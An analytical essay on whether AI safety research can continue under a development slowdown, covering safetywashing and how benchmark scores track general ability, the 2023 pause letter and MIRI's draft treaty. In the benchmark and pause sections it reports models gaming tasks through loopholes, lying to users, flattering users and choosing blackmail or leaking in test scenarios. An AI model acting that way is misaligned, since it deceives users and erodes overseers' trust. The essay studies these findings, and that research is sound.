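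A middle position is to decide case by case. Researchers would widely publish low-risk work, such as another example of a known kind of circuit, and show foundational findings first to a small trusted group. This requires them to recognise a risky finding in advance. A cautious reviewer in early 2022 might have flagged the induction-head paper, because it offered an explanation of the ability that made GPT-3 useful, but is unlikely to have predicted its use in state-space models. Some researchers thought they should decide earlier, when choosing a project, since work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing.

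Others would go further and stop most current safety research, or keep it inside secure organisations. They argue that this research fixes the visible failures of today's systems, which gives developers free help with their products and leaves only failures that people can't foresee.

### The ten-to-one calculation

One argument against secrecy or a halt compares the sizes of the two fields. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and both groups are equally good at capabilities research. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, the effort going into it would rise by 10%. Progress would rise by less, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Safety research that helps capabilities only by accident should add even less. If secrecy halved the speed of safety research, it would slow safety far more than it slowed capabilities.

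Suppose capabilities researchers alone would take ten years to build some dangerous system. With the full 10% boost, they would take $10/1.1 \approx 9.1$ years, about eleven months less. Safety researchers would therefore have at least 9.1 years at full speed if the findings were published, compared with ten years at half speed, or five years' worth of work, if they were kept secret.

More generally, let $f$ be the fraction by which published safety work speeds up capabilities, and $s$ the speed of safety research under secrecy as a fraction of its normal speed. Publishing allows more safety work before the dangerous system arrives if

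$$\frac{1}{1+f} > s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{1}{s} - 1.$$

If secrecy slows safety research by half ($s = 0.5$), publishing is better unless it doubles the pace of capabilities progress. But 0.5 was only a guess. If secrecy slowed safety research by 10%, publishing would be better only if it sped up capabilities progress by less than 11%, and at a 5% slowdown that threshold would be about 5%. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against keeping everything secret, but a weak one against holding back a few papers, which might slow safety research very little.

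It also counts all safety work as equally useful and gives no value to extra time in itself. Someone who wants that time for passing laws or negotiating treaties will value the eleven months more.

The most doubtful assumption is that safety researchers' ideas are worth no more to capabilities than anyone else's. The calculation fails if safety researchers have rare, very valuable insights more often than capabilities researchers do. The existence of such insights isn't enough, because capabilities researchers have them too and the average already includes them. Safety researchers might have them more often because they ask different questions. A team that wants to know why a model works may notice something that ten teams working on the same crowded problem all missed, while an eleventh team on that problem would mostly repeat what the others are doing.

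RLHF is the obvious candidate for exceeding the 10% limit. Christiano's critic put ChatGPT's effect at sixteen weeks of faster AI development at most, and three insights of that size would use up the eleven months that the calculation allows for a decade. Christiano's own estimates were much lower, and nothing in the H3 or Mamba results suggests that induction heads had an effect that large. So the limit may well hold for interpretability, but it looks less certain for safety research as a whole.

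### Interpretability as a way to improve models

Interpretability may have added so little to capabilities because it isn't yet good enough to be much use for anything. If so, better tools would help both safety and capabilities. Recent assessments give this explanation some support.

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. His examples include H3 and a related architecture called BASED, better steering of language models through their internal activity, and improved image models. He also says that careful study of how older transformers kept track of word order led to new methods that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts works in the field and was answering its sceptics, so he had a reason to count generously, and he includes informal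 analysis that many people would call ordinary engineering. A narrower definition of interpretability would shorten the list and might exclude the word-order example, which has had the clearest effect on current commercial models.

Potts writes that he still has no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other finding about the model's internals. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues add that safety-critical fields such as medicine make little use of interpretability findings because nobody can certify them. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly right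 but impossible to compare.

The small spillovers are therefore weaker evidence for claim C than they seem, because much of the field's safety benefit also lies in the future. Potts recommends that interpretability researchers seek more concrete successes in improving models and "diversify away from AI safety". That is sensible advice for a field that wants recognition and talented recruits, but if researchers follow it, a slowdown that exempted interpretability by name would also exempt projects explicitly meant to build better models.

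## Safety benchmarks tested against general ability

Anyone who wants to exempt safety research from a slowdown needs a way to recognise it, and the name of a field is a poor guide. Ren and colleagues checked whether generally more capable models also score higher on the benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that researchers use to measure the safety of AI systems. On around half of the benchmarks, they did. A developer can raise its score on one of these just by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

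### From a table of scores to a correlation

The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have only been pretrained. All were open models from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5, so they are more than two years behind the frontier of late 2026.

Ren and colleagues first made a table with one row per model and one column for each of twelve ability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They standardised each column to a mean of 0 and variance of 1 so that a test with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

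They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's general ability score is

$$s_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}.$$

The ability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table for chat models and 78.3% for base models. Among the chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral. The score gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better. One of the researchers said that a plain average would probably have given similar results, in the discussion of a summary of the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. For base models, the score had a 96.5% correlation with the computation used in training, although it was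 calculated only from test results.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues scored the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher numbers always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings. They call the result the capabilities correlation. It is a Spearman rank correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The five models below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 the lowest.

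| Model | General ability | Moral knowledge quiz | Resistance to flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 (1) | 41 (1) | 70 (4) |
| B | −1.0 (2) | 55 (3) | 74 (5) |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 52 (2) | 61 (3) |
| D | 2.0 (4) | 68 (4) | 55 (1) |
| E | 4.0 (5) | 74 (5) | 58 (2) |

On the quiz, only B and C are out of order, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. On flattery, the differences are −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3. Their squares add up to 36, so $\rho = 1 - 216/120 = -0.80$. Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and −80%.

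A correlation between ranks doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If the quiz scores had been 71, 73, 72, 74 and 75, the correlation would still be 90%, but the best model would be only four points ahead of the worst. A commenter on the summary raised this problem, and one of the researchers agreed that such a benchmark is less open to safetywashing, because a method that really improved safety would usually stand out against such small differences.

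For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They count correlations below 40% as low.

### Which safety scores rise with ability

The table gives results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
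|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers a model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
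| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1%* |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite a trick | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

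*Correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of the general ability score.

The moral benchmarks are at opposite ends of the table. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify a moral consideration, a kind of knowledge that increases with model size. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this difference as an explanation but warn against relying on it for a benchmark nobody has measured.

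A negative value means that more capable models scored as less safe. In the sycophancy tests, more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. For WMDP, the negative value follows from the scoring. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and each correct answer lowers the safety score. Researchers use it to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. A model that guesses at random also gets a very good safety score, so they have to check that a method hasn't simply damaged the model.

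Robustness benchmarks test whether a model holds up under attack. More capable models did better on the benchmarks made of altered or unusually difficult text. AdvGLUE, for example, adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to an ordinary set of language tasks. Its correlation with general ability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original tasks, so the changes did almost nothing to make it measure something other than general ability. More capable models did not better resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. The correlation was −42.8% when another language model wrote the jailbreaks and −28.4% when a computer search produced strings of characters to add to the request.

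Image classifiers showed the same split. Their scores on naturally difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while their scores on images in which an attacker had made small, calculated changes to the pixels had a −41.8% correlation with it.

### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score and RMS calibration error both measure calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Lower is better for both. Ren and colleagues reversed both scores so that higher meant safer, then compared them with accuracy on MMLU. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error.

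The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a simple version that considers only the model's chosen answer, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E[(a_c-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[a_c(1-a_c)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $a_c$ is how often the model is right when it states that confidence. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part alone.

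Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer. Its Brier score is only about 0.098, with 0.008 from calibration and 0.09 from refinement. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is right more often.

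The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but it is misleading for ranking different models. RMS calibration error is better for ranking, although its independence from ability is less clear than the 20.1% correlation suggests. On two other question sets, its correlations with accuracy were 38.6% and 47.9%, and the second is above Ren and colleagues' limit for a low correlation.

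### Defining safety research by what scale doesn't fix

Based on these results, Ren and colleagues define safety research as research that is measurably separable from general ability. They want anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its capabilities correlation, and developers to claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved relative to capabilities.

One of their reasons is that benchmarks influence what researchers work on. GPQA's creators intended it for research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues say that researchers increasingly use the term to mean process supervision and better mathematics scores. They also found developers using a benchmark in ways its creators had warned against. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions that state the answer, as a comparison for the ambiguous questions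 that test for stereotypes. Scores on the plain questions had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported results on the plain questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

Their other reason comes from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake clever methods that don't. If a safety problem shrinks as models get bigger, adamk and colleagues argue, safety researchers can leave it to capabilities researchers and work on problems that will remain. This choice matters more if AI systems begin to automate AI research, because safety researchers may then have little computing power and time.

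Ren and colleagues also argue that theoretical arguments about alignment are a poor guide to which problems will remain. For most areas they list plausible arguments on both sides, then show that the measurements differ from one benchmark to the next. The robustness results are a good example, since people had made much the same case for both groups of benchmarks. But the researchers chose the arguments themselves and did not ask theorists to predict the correlations in advance. They make a good case for measuring, but these choices weaken their claim that alignment theory is counterproductive.

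They left out areas without established benchmarks, including anomaly detection and transparency, which covers much of interpretability. A funder who adopted their definition would still have no way to measure a project that tries to explain how a model works.

### Later tests on newer models

Several later studies repeated or extended this work. They support the broad finding that some safety scores correlate with general ability and others don't, but also show that individual correlations can be fragile.

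*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) followed the recommendation to design a benchmark that separates safety from ability. It put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press statement, then checked whether the model contradicted the answer it gave consistently when asked about the same fact neutrally several times. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent answer can't be counted as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent answers.

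The same paper notes that bigger models did worse on TruthfulQA among early language models, because they repeated more popular misconceptions, but did better among later ones. In 2024, adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a similar reversal for sycophancy.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models resort to dangerous actions. It found a correlation of only about 10% between models' safety and their standing in a popular ranking of chatbots by user votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top but was among the least safe models tested, while Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked highly and was much safer than most.

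The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability scores than to scores on other benchmarks for the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with ability was strongly negative. The broad findings held for models released before and after October 2024. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias.

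Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test mattered at least as much as its subject. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. Most of the ability tests in the 2024 results were multiple choice or had one correct answer, while the jailbreak tests used free-form answers, so the format may explain some of the low correlations for jailbreaks. It can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses free-form answers and its correlation with ability was 78.7%.

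*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and identifies the unsafe ones. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its flagged records that are in fact unsafe. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records the model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only 16%, although both scores are calculated from the same answers.

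R-Judge is a clear example of Ren and colleagues' point that a low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good. Specificity looks like a better safety measure than F1 under their 40% limit, but a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect specificity score and catch nothing. F1 has the opposite weakness, since a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

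Wang and colleagues also show that correlations can change greatly with the choice of models. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge appeared to trade off against safety on another benchmark, which gives higher scores to agents that complete less of a harmful task. The correlation was −64%, but with 18 models it was 2%. On a test of whether models would blackmail someone or leak secrets in a fictional scenario, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −44% across 21 models, but this weakened to −16% across 40. The 2024 study used only 26 chat models. If those models were independent, a measured correlation of 20% would be compatible with anything from about −20% to 55%, and many of them came from the same families, which adds to the uncertainty. This problem affects the correlations near 80% much less than the ones near the 40% limit.

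Wang and colleagues found a difference between developers that is more encouraging for people who want to separate safety from capability. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. After the researchers adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, the developer still accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on this test and more than half on a jailbreak test. The study can't show what caused the differences, and it included only a few models from each company. But the results suggest that a developer's choices affect safety in ways that these measures of ability don't capture.

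Other researchers question whether safety and ability scores should be independent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a benchmark may rightly rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several agent benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or that they misbehave more on their own. If capability itself creates the danger, scores on a good safety benchmark should fall as capability rises.

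### Benchmarks and research projects are different things

These correlations compare finished models, but claim C is about what a research project adds. A commenter on adamk and colleagues' summary pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could become positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for asking which problems will persist.

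In the study, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with ability among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Base models have not learned to refuse, and the more capable ones are presumably better at producing whatever the prompt asks for. The benchmark was the same for both groups, and the difference is most likely because developers had trained the chat models to refuse some requests.

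A benchmark's correlation with general ability is a poor guide to a project's effects, as RLHF shows. Across models, people's preferences largely follow general ability, with a correlation of 62.1% on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Yet RLHF made people prefer a small model to one more than a hundred times its size, which nobody could have predicted from that correlation. The research on induction heads had no safety benchmark, so there was no correlation to calculate, but it still helped designers of new architectures.

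To learn what a project does, researchers can apply its method to a fixed model and measure safety and general ability before and after, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Ren and colleagues considered a rule requiring everyone to hold the model fixed, but argued that such rules don't last. For example, researchers studying corrupted images began with measures that controlled for general ability and later drifted away from them. This drift is a good reason to design benchmarks that are hard to misuse. It doesn't justify a funder in accepting a project as safety research because its benchmark has a low correlation with general ability, or in rejecting one because the correlation is high.

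A safety property can also matter when it is closely correlated with general ability. A model that invents medical facts can hurt someone today, even if its successor will invent fewer. The correlation doesn't show how capable a model has to be before the problem is small enough to ignore.

Using separability as a definition creates another problem. In the same summary, adamk and colleagues say that, ideally, researchers would find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that safety improves automatically as models do. A method that achieved this would raise the correlation between its safety benchmark and general capabilities, and further work on the problem would stop counting as safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that the list of safety problems will change over time. A changing list is reasonable guidance for someone choosing a research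 topic, but awkward for a law or a five-year grant that has to say in advance what it covers.

The advice to leave some problems to scale assumes that capabilities will keep improving, as does Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply about waiting for stronger models. In a slowdown, safety researchers would have to work directly on truthfulness and the other problems that scale had been reducing. Much of that work would also make models more useful, so a regulator who exempted only research with a low capabilities correlation would block work on problems the slowdown had left unsolved.

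## The 2023 pause letter and the proposals that followed it

The best-known public call for a slowdown is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, released this open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The case for the pause depends on claim B, that development can slow without stopping safety work, because a six-month pause on larger models would help only if people could make AI safer using the models they already had.

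### Six months without a larger model

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every major developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will to do it.

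The signatories wanted developers to refocus research on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Making systems more accurate is ordinary capabilities research. The letter was evidently meant more to stop the growth of the largest models than to separate safety from capabilities. The FAQ suggests measuring a model's power by the amount of computation in its training run. Under a rule based on that measure, companies could have kept improving GPT-4, and might even have developed reasoning models such as o1, because reinforcement learning starts from a model that already exists.

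Six months after the letter, MIT Technology Review (2023) confirmed that the pause had not happened. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that AI work was continuing rapidly, but that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. By then the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). On the letter's first anniversary, the institute concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. The episode is good evidence that competing companies won't stop just because many people ask them to, but it provides no evidence about what safety researchers would have done with the time.

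### Would a pause starve safety research?

Six months after the letter, the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage the research it was supposed to help. That part of her case has four premises:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers have to see how capable models misbehave, correct them and check the results.
2. GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, so researchers who could study nothing stronger would learn little more.
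3. Alignment research was poor before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, because researchers had no general model to study.
4. Alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so alignment research can't flourish while capabilities research is on hold.

She concluded that a pause would cause a "winter" in alignment research, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

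The need for experiments is the best supported of these premises. As Christiano conceded, most of the follow-up work to RLHF went poorly even with GPT-3. But most experiments could continue during a pause. A researcher can alter an existing model, test it and alter it again within days, although she can't try the same method on the next, more capable generation.

That is a serious loss if methods often stop working as models improve. Suppose a method that still works has a 25% chance of failing at each new generation. After three generations without a test, the chance that it still works is $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$. Researchers could estimate the failure rate during a pause by developing a method on a weak model and then trying it on successively stronger ones that already exist. But they couldn't study a problem that only appears in models stronger than any they have.

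Belrose's claim about GPT-4 looks much weaker now. She reasonably set aside jailbreaks, because even a well-meaning assistant can be tricked. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites failures that don't depend on anyone tricking the model. The leading models of 2025, especially reasoning models, exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts. This suggests that the methods that seemed to work on GPT-4 weren't good enough, but a pause at GPT-4 might also have kept researchers from seeing how they fell short. Still, researchers hadn't learned everything they could from older models. In 2025, Muşat and colleagues were still discovering new things about induction heads in two-layer transformers.

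The years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to what a pause would do. Belrose's main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that led theoretical work on AI risk and has since said that its efforts failed. But the field had few researchers and little money in those years, so the lack of models wasn't its only handicap. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 and everything that came before it. RLHF, which Belrose counts among the field's successes, comes from the period she criticises and began with the sort of toy experiment she had in mind.

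She is right that alignment methods such as RLHF tend to add capability. This counts against claim C, and it would also count against claim B if a pause banned all research that made models better. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was much narrower. Ouyang and colleagues could have carried out the whole InstructGPT project under it, since they were working with GPT-3.

Some safety work needs time more than it needs new models. Other teams have to repeat important experiments, auditors have to learn their job, and new researchers take years to train. Interpretability researchers who disagree about why a model behaves as it does need time to study that model, and frequent new models tend to draw attention away from it. The six-month pause proposed in the letter is too short for most of this work, which is a weakness, but it is also too short to cause much of an AI winter.

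Belrose's argument is stronger for longer pauses. She also worried that hardware would keep improving during a pause. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years, and if that continued, it would be 16 times greater after ten years. Lifting the pause all at once would then cause a sudden jump in capabilities, leaving safety researchers no chance to study the stages in between. At the same rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15% to the computing power per dollar ($2^{0.5/2.5} \approx 1.15$), although companies could also stockpile chips.

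The premise about experiments therefore holds, but the others are either wrong or too weak to show that a short pause would deprive safety research of what it needs. The need for experiments may be a sufficient argument on its own against a halt of ten years or more. People can also count published papers to check how often safety researchers really need the newest models.

### Pausing later instead

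Some people who share Belrose's concern about experiments prefer a conditional pause. Regulators would let development continue until a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability in a standard test. The developer would then have to stop making its models more capable until it could show that the danger wouldn't materialise. For example, the test might measure whether a model can copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. A developer would have to stop once its model could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability. Such a model would still fail at the whole task, which would leave some margin for error. Amodei has proposed capability thresholds of the same kind.

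The timing of a pause determines which models safety researchers can study during it. If the six-month pause had begun in March 2025 instead of March 2023, they could have studied reasoning models rather than GPT-4, and the failures of reasoning models were closer to the ones people fear from future systems. Clearer evidence of danger might also persuade governments to accept a longer pause.

A conditional pause also changes companies' incentives. During a fixed six-month pause, a company that wants to resume training only has to wait. If it has to demonstrate safety first, it has a commercial reason to fund safety research. It also has a commercial reason to choose tests that make its models look safe, so someone else would have to set the standard.

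Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and by the time a test finds one, the model already exists. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. In the meantime, AI chips spread to more places and become harder to track. If a model can already do much of AI research, its owner could use it to find more efficient algorithms, which would partly offset any limit on hardware.

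These objections are strong if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't show that an early pause is better for research. Safety researchers would probably learn more per month during a later pause, up to the point where the models are too dangerous to study or progress is too fast to stop. Nobody knows when that point will come, and much of the disagreement about when to pause comes from different guesses about it. People who think it is near will want to pause now and accept weaker models to study, while people who think it is far off will want to wait.

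### A ban on superintelligence

Later proposals went further than the 2023 letter. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Scher et al.).

Safety research has a larger role in the proposed ban on superintelligence than it had in the 2023 letter. The pause could have ended after six months whatever researchers had found, while the ban would last until they had convinced most of their colleagues that superintelligence could be built safely. Read literally, the ban would also give safety researchers more models to study, because companies could keep training stronger systems that fell short of superintelligence. But nobody knows how much more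 training would produce superintelligence, so a government that took the ban seriously would have to stop companies some way short of it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, drafted an agreement that would do this. It begins with the United States and China and is meant to cover the world. They define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, they limit the computation used to train it. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

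| Training computation | Rule in the draft | A past training run in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report or approval | InstructGPT's largest reinforcement learning run, about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques | GPT-3, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-R1, about $4 \times 10^{24}$ |

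The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the draft's ceiling is less than a tenth of the level at which the 2023 letter would have stopped companies. The halt could also last for decades.

Academic safety research would mostly fit under these limits. Anyone could own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Running at half their top speed, 16 chips would take about 15 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations and four years to perform $10^{24}$. Interpretability researchers who examine finished models train little or nothing, so the training limits would barely affect them. Work on the largest existing models might need more chips and therefore a monitored facility, but the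 draft lets people keep using those models.

Researchers who invent new training methods would have more trouble. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a run could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a new technique as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. An alignment team with a promising method could test it at small scale, as the InstructGPT team could have done, but would then have to wait for the agreement's technical body to add it to the list before using it in a larger run.

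The draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including training runs above the ceiling. Either the United States or China can veto an exception. MIRI's summary mentions specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". Researchers could therefore in principle get the newer models that Belrose thought they needed, but only if both governments trusted them. The technical body could also test new models itself to adjust the limits, but it would keep the details of its results secret by default, so other researchers would learn little from them.

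### Restricting research as well as training

A limit on computation alone would not last, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, which needs no approval, could match a present-day run at the ceiling of $10^{24}$. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that computation is a better guide to ability when research controls slow this progress in algorithms.

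The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required.
- Ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise get around the limits.
- Advances in making AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would sort this research into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a prohibited one, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. All other research would remain legal. Article VIII, which contains these rules, names medicine, climate modelling and several other applications as work to encourage. It doesn't mention alignment or interpretability. Whether a safety project was legal would depend on how far it would advance capabilities, not on its purpose.

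This definition classifies research by its effect, and it would have treated the earlier cases differently. Olsson and colleagues would probably have been free to publish their work on induction heads. The designers of H3 and Mamba could well have needed permission, because their architectures were more efficient. RLHF is hard to classify, and officials could reasonably disagree about it. Its benefit to small models looks like a dramatic saving in computation, but a model that follows instructions better is not obviously closer to superintelligence.

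MIRI's team had earlier worked on a broader rule, *Article VIII*, which appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It restricts any change to frontier methods that would improve capabilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI, which would clearly have covered RLHF. The newer wording adds the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically", so it restricts less safety research but requires far more judgement. Companies would press officials to interpret it narrowly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a good boundary from a bad one. One of the drafters has said the team doesn't yet have good answers about the details.

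Belrose had predicted that safety researchers would end up needing government approval, and that this would slow them down much as drug regulation slows medicine. Under the draft, her prediction would come true for anyone developing new training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they have a sound reason for doing it here, since a halt that ignored algorithms would weaken every year. But the restrictions would hold back alignment methods that change how models are trained, and these have so far done more for the safety of commercial models than interpretability has.

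The draft also depends on claim B holding for much longer than the 2023 letter did. One possible condition for ending the halt is an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems. Yet Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when people couldn't recover from a mistake. Researchers would have to build their record on weaker models and then argue that it applies to stronger ones. Scher and colleagues think this is better than meeting the hard problems unprepared, and they doubt that early AI systems could be trusted to solve them during a short pause. If they are right about the danger, the halt is worth having even if safety research slows considerably, but that does little to support claim B.

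### Methods that only careful companies adopt

By 2026, people inside the leading companies were making similar arguments. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which considers a global pause unworkable, quoted Anthropic as wanting the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to stop. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone.

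The same problem threatens claim A, the idea that safety work can succeed without slowing development. Where no law requires companies to use safety research, careful companies lose time adopting new precautions that reckless ones ignore. In the worst case, good safety research then puts the most reckless company in front. Suppose two companies each need ten months to build a new generation of models, and the careful one adds a month of safety tests. After five generations it is five months behind. If researchers discover enough new hazards to justify two months of tests, it loses ten months over five generations, which is long enough for its rival to build another. The gap may grow faster than this, because the leader also attracts more investment and has better AI systems to help build the next ones.

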